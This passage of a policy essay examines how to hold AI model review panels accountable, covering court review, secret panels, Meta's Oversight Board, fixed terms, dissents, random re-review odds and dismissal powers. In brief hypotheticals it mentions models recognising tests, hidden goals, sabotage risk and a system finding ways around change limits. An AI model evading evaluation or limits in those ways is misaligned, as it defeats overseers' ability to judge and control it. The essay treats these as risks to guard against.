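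Rost did all 36 ratings himself, and another rater might disagree with some of them. The ratings also can't show whether the strain comes from the technology or from weak institutions. The companies' voluntary commitments get a better mark for corrigibility than the UK institute because companies can correct their own models. But the institute tests models from the same companies, which can still correct them. The ratings describe the position in early 2026. METR's later access to Anthropic has improved the flow of information, but still no outside body can impose consequences.

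### How courts review work they cannot redo

Judges have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during the US Supreme Court's deliberations over a technical air pollution dispute, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

American courts also have a more demanding method, hard-look review. Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that judges who can't tell whether a decision is correct can still check that the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. Those must be the agency's real reasons, not justifications its lawyers thought of afterwards.

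In the leading case, from 1983, an American agency had required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. Manufacturers planned to use automatic belts that were easy to detach. The agency decided too many people would detach them and scrapped the whole requirement. The Supreme Court found this unlawful because the agency had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The judges could reach that conclusion without working out how many lives airbags would save.

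Under that decision, an agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors that Congress didn't want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgement. Suppose the seven clear a model despite a memo in their file from one member, warning that the model recognised half the tests. If their published reasons don't address the memo, a judge could send the verdict back without taking a view on how much test recognition matters. A judge could also ask why the panel counted cheating as evidence of ability last year and ignored it this year.

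Hard-look review offers much less protection when a panel discusses a danger but misjudges it. In the same month as the airbag case, the Supreme Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. The Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and most AI review involves such predictions.

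The method is also slow. In his 2026 article, Caputo describes a recent change to the American limit on fine-particle pollution. The agency took three years to change one number, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page explanation. An AI panel that worked at this speed would finish long after the model had gone out of use. Caputo hopes that AI will help judges and legislators question such records more easily. They would have to avoid relying on a model made by the company whose case they were hearing.

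### Secret, private and advisory panels

A court needs a record to conduct hard-look review. Judges can read confidential files in private, but a citizen who brings a case can't dispute evidence she hasn't seen. Under Executive Order 14409, even the criteria for reviewing models are secret, so she wouldn't know what the reviewers were supposed to consider. The court could let a lawyer with security clearance read the file for her, though the lawyer couldn't tell her what was in it.

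Private reviewers are mostly not subject to this kind of review, because the American statute behind it covers federal agencies. A citizen can't ask a court to set aside METR's view of Anthropic or a ruling by the Standards Authority. Under the FRONTIER Act, she might be able to challenge the Commerce Department's decision to license a verifier, but probably not the verifier's verdict.

English courts have been more willing to review private bodies. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, a City of London body with no basis in statute or contract, because the Panel performed a public function and had enormous practical power. The same principle might cover a private AI reviewer whose approval companies needed in practice.

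Courts may also refuse to review a panel that only advises. In 1994 the US Supreme Court refused to review how a federal commission had chosen military bases for closure, because the commission's report was a recommendation and the president made the final decision. If the seven only advise a minister, a court would have to examine the minister's decision instead. It should then require the minister to explain why he followed the panel, because otherwise no judge would examine the real reasons for the decision, which would be in the panel's report.

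### Who may appeal

An AI company that can't release its model loses money, so it has a reason to appeal and can easily show a court that it was harmed. If the panel wrongly clears a dangerous model, the harm is a slightly higher chance of disaster for everyone. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, observe that plaintiffs in some countries must show a concrete injury, which makes it difficult to sue over harm that hasn't happened yet.

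If only developers can appeal a panel's decisions, higher bodies will correct its false alarms but not the dangers it misses. Reviewers who dislike being overruled could gradually become more lenient about which models they clear.

A legislature could pay a public advocate to read the panel's files and appeal against its decisions to clear AI systems. American law has had a similar arrangement since 2015 for the secret court that approves surveillance for intelligence purposes. The court normally hears only from the government, but in important cases it can appoint outsiders with security clearance to argue for privacy and civil liberties.

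Cohen and Suzor argue that the public should have more ways to challenge decisions about AI, which they call contestability. They think it requires groups that can organise, power divided among several institutions, and information that doesn't come only from the people in charge. They cite Australia's "robodebt" scheme, in which the government used an unlawful automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients. People complained to the department and campaigned online, a whistleblower went to the press, and lawyers brought a class action. An ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission investigated the scheme.

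The robodebt victims knew something was wrong because they received letters demanding money they didn't owe. The public gets no such notice when seven reviewers underestimate the risk of sabotage, so the right to object to that kind of mistake is most useful to someone who can read the file, such as a public advocate or a dissenting member of the panel.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Since 2020, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has let an Oversight Board of outsiders overrule its decisions about individual posts. Meta has promised to restore or remove a post if the Board tells it to. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but Meta is free to refuse them.

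In June 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened to have political opponents beaten up. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but didn't suspend the accounts.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is a respectable record for a body without legal power. But the figure counts minor wording changes and major policy changes equally, so the recommendations Meta refused may include the most important ones.

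The Board has also had trouble getting information. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed the scale of a Facebook programme that exempted many prominent users from normal enforcement, and the Board then complained that Facebook hadn't been fully forthcoming about it. The Board also can't stop Meta from changing the rules that the Board applies. In January 2025 Meta loosened its policy on hateful speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The Board later criticised the company for acting hastily.

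In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, Julie Owono, a founding member, acknowledges other weaknesses. Meta picked many of the first members, including Owono, though the Board now recruits its own. All the Board's funding still comes from Meta, through a trust. Owono doesn't think this has compromised the Board's independence, but she would prefer a fund that the whole industry paid into.

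Its members want AI companies to set up stronger bodies. Yoshino and Lemos recommend funding that a company can't take back, fixed and staggered terms, dismissal only for cause, and published decisions with reasons. The company would have to respond publicly to both advice and binding rulings. They find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lacking by these standards. Its appointees now form a majority of the company's board, but its governing agreement is secret, trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it in ways that few outsiders understand. Another member, Nossel, criticises the document Anthropic wrote to guide its model's behaviour in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. According to Yoshino and Lemos, she objects that the document has no means of enforcement and doesn't recognise users' rights.

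Members of Meta's Oversight Board naturally think well of it. Rumman Chowdhury, a critic of industry self-regulation, argued in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* that a governing body shouldn't depend on the goodwill of chief executives for its existence. The Board's authority comes from a promise by Meta and extends to no other company. In July 2026 it published a report on whether leading AI models restrict free expression, but it had no formal way to influence the companies whose models it had tested, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes.

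The Board's method also suits social media better than AI safety. If Meta restores a post a month late, the harm is usually limited, and the Board can correct mistakes one at a time. A ruling on a dangerous AI model a month after its release might come too late. Owono accepts that a body that only reacts to harm is too slow for AI, and would give an oversight body the duty and resources to anticipate risks. The seven would therefore need their binding power before a model is released, when their evidence is weakest.

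### Terms, end dates, hearings and dissents

Legislators can build some correction into a panel without reopening individual verdicts.

Fixed terms give the public a regular chance to replace poor reviewers, and staggering them makes it harder for one government to choose the whole panel. If the seven reviewers served seven-year terms and one seat opened every year, a government in office for four years would fill four seats, a majority. With 14-year terms and a vacancy every two years, as on the board of America's central bank, it would normally fill only two. But a reviewer appointed in 2012 would still be judging models in 2026. Seven-year terms are probably a better compromise for AI, provided the government and the opposition share the appointments and nobody can serve twice. Members who can't be reappointed have less reason to please whoever appointed them.

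A sunset clause ends a panel's mandate on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This gives the public a scheduled debate, but it can also end a useful body by accident. In July 2023 an American programme that inspected chemical plants for vulnerability to terrorism lapsed because Congress failed to renew it. If companies could release AI models without any review after a lapse, a company that disliked the panel could get rid of it just by delaying the renewal bill. Companies would want the bill to pass if the law instead banned releases without a verdict from the panel.

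Legislative hearings let elected politicians question reviewers in public, but politicians may not know what to ask, and witnesses may not come. In 2019 the House of Commons found Dominic Cummings, a political campaigner, in contempt for refusing to give evidence to a committee, but it only admonished him. Letters are weaker still. Leicht complains in *Send Them In* that when American lawmakers write to AI companies, the companies' own employees soon disavow the replies. He instead wants the government to empower outside evaluators to investigate incidents.

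Politicians can learn what to ask from a dissent. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, insisted on adding an appendix to its report. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 from management. A senator could ask NASA to explain that gap without knowing how a rocket booster worked. If one of the seven thinks a model may have hidden goals, a published dissent would give a committee a similar basis for questions.

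If a panel publishes its dissents, a company could use a single lenient member to discredit a strict verdict, and members might exaggerate their disagreements to get attention. Publishing them is still useful because disagreements among members are the best clues outsiders have to the panel's mistakes.

### Reviewing some verdicts again

A second panel could re-review a random sample of the verdicts. Suppose it takes 20% of them and catches half of the flawed ones it examines. The chance that it discovers any particular flawed verdict is then

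0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

If the first panel has issued ten flawed verdicts, and the second panel's chances of catching them are independent, the probability of at least one discovery is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So the public has about a 65% chance of learning of at least one flawed verdict. With 20 flawed verdicts the chance rises to 88%, and with three it falls to 27%. Re-review is therefore likely to expose a bad panel but not one that rarely makes mistakes.

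Random checking offers much less protection against any single mistake. On average, the second panel would find one of the ten flawed verdicts and miss the other nine. If just one of the ten concerned a catastrophic danger, the panel would have a 90% chance of missing it. A legislature could require a second review of every verdict on the most capable models and random checks of the rest.

The second panel also has to differ from the first. If its members had the same training and used the same tests, they might catch only a tenth of the flawed verdicts they re-examined, and the chance of finding at least one of the ten would fall to 18%. They could also wrongly fault sound verdicts. If there were 90 of these, the second panel would re-examine about 18, and faulting 5% of those would produce roughly one false discovery for every real one. Somebody would therefore have to settle disagreements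 between the panels.

Financial auditors already have their work reviewed by an outside body. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects a selection of audits every year. In its 2023 inspections, it judged that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits it examined. The Board tends to choose audits it considers risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Even so, investors can learn things about auditors from these inspections that they couldn't learn from any individual audit report.

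Some verdicts will need a new review because the model has changed. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices agree in advance which changes they may make without new approval, and Rost thinks other regulators could copy this. The seven could specify, for example, that a company may fix faults but must come back if it gives a model new tools or trains it further. Rost warns that a capable enough system might find ways around such limits.

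A legislature could also make assessors pay for bad verdicts. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, so that insurers would assess the risks with their own money at stake. An insurer that underestimated the danger of AI fraud would soon lose money on claims. But no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, so insurers would have little reason to worry about losses larger than those that would bankrupt them.

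### The power to dismiss

Politicians who can dismiss reviewers for bad work can also dismiss them for good work that is inconvenient. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics within hours of a report showing weak job growth, claiming without evidence that she had rigged the figures.

American AI testing has already suffered from political interference. The government dismantled and repurposed the US AI Safety Institute, which Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) cites as an example of how fragile official bodies can be. Senior officials fired the new head of its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within days of his appointment in 2026, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staffer. The rest of the staff were reportedly under orders not to work for much of the crisis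 that followed Anthropic's Mythos model.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes, shows that a statute isn't always enough to keep an oversight body working. Congress gave the board five seats, but vacancies have often left it unable to function. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* reports that the board had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one of them identified as a technologist. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. One member remained, too few to start new investigations.

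The Supreme Court has since made such removals easier. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo sees this as part of an attempt to make government easier to understand. He distinguishes between understanding the reasons for a decision and knowing who is responsible for it. If the president controls every agency, voters at least know who is responsible.

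The argument for letting a president dismiss the panel has some force, since voters would otherwise have nobody to blame. But the threat of dismissal can influence reviewers even if nobody is dismissed. A reviewer who fears for her job may soften "dangerous" to "uncertain", and the public will see only a cautious verdict, so voters can't blame the president for the pressure behind it.

It would be safer to separate the power to overrule a verdict from the power to punish the people who wrote it. Cohen and Suzor describe drug companies in which the chief executive has to sign any decision to override a quality control manager's adverse findings. The findings stay on record, and the executive can't later claim ignorance.

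In Britain, the Treasury normally can't tell the Bank of England where to set interest rates. In extreme economic circumstances it may do so by an order, which it must put before Parliament and which lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. No government has ever used the power. A minister could likewise overrule the panel by issuing a public order that gives reasons and goes to an early vote in parliament. An order to release a model should take effect only after the vote, because parliament can't undo a release as easily as a delay. Dismissal would require proving misconduct or incompetence to a separate body, and disagreeing with the minister wouldn't count as either.

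After *Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't stop the president from dismissing members of a powerful federal panel. It could instead put the panel under its own control, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. But in 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so such a panel could investigate and report but couldn't block a release. If Congress wants reviewers with that power, it could at least require them to send every verdict to Congress and the president on the same day, so that nobody could make them change it without leaving a record.
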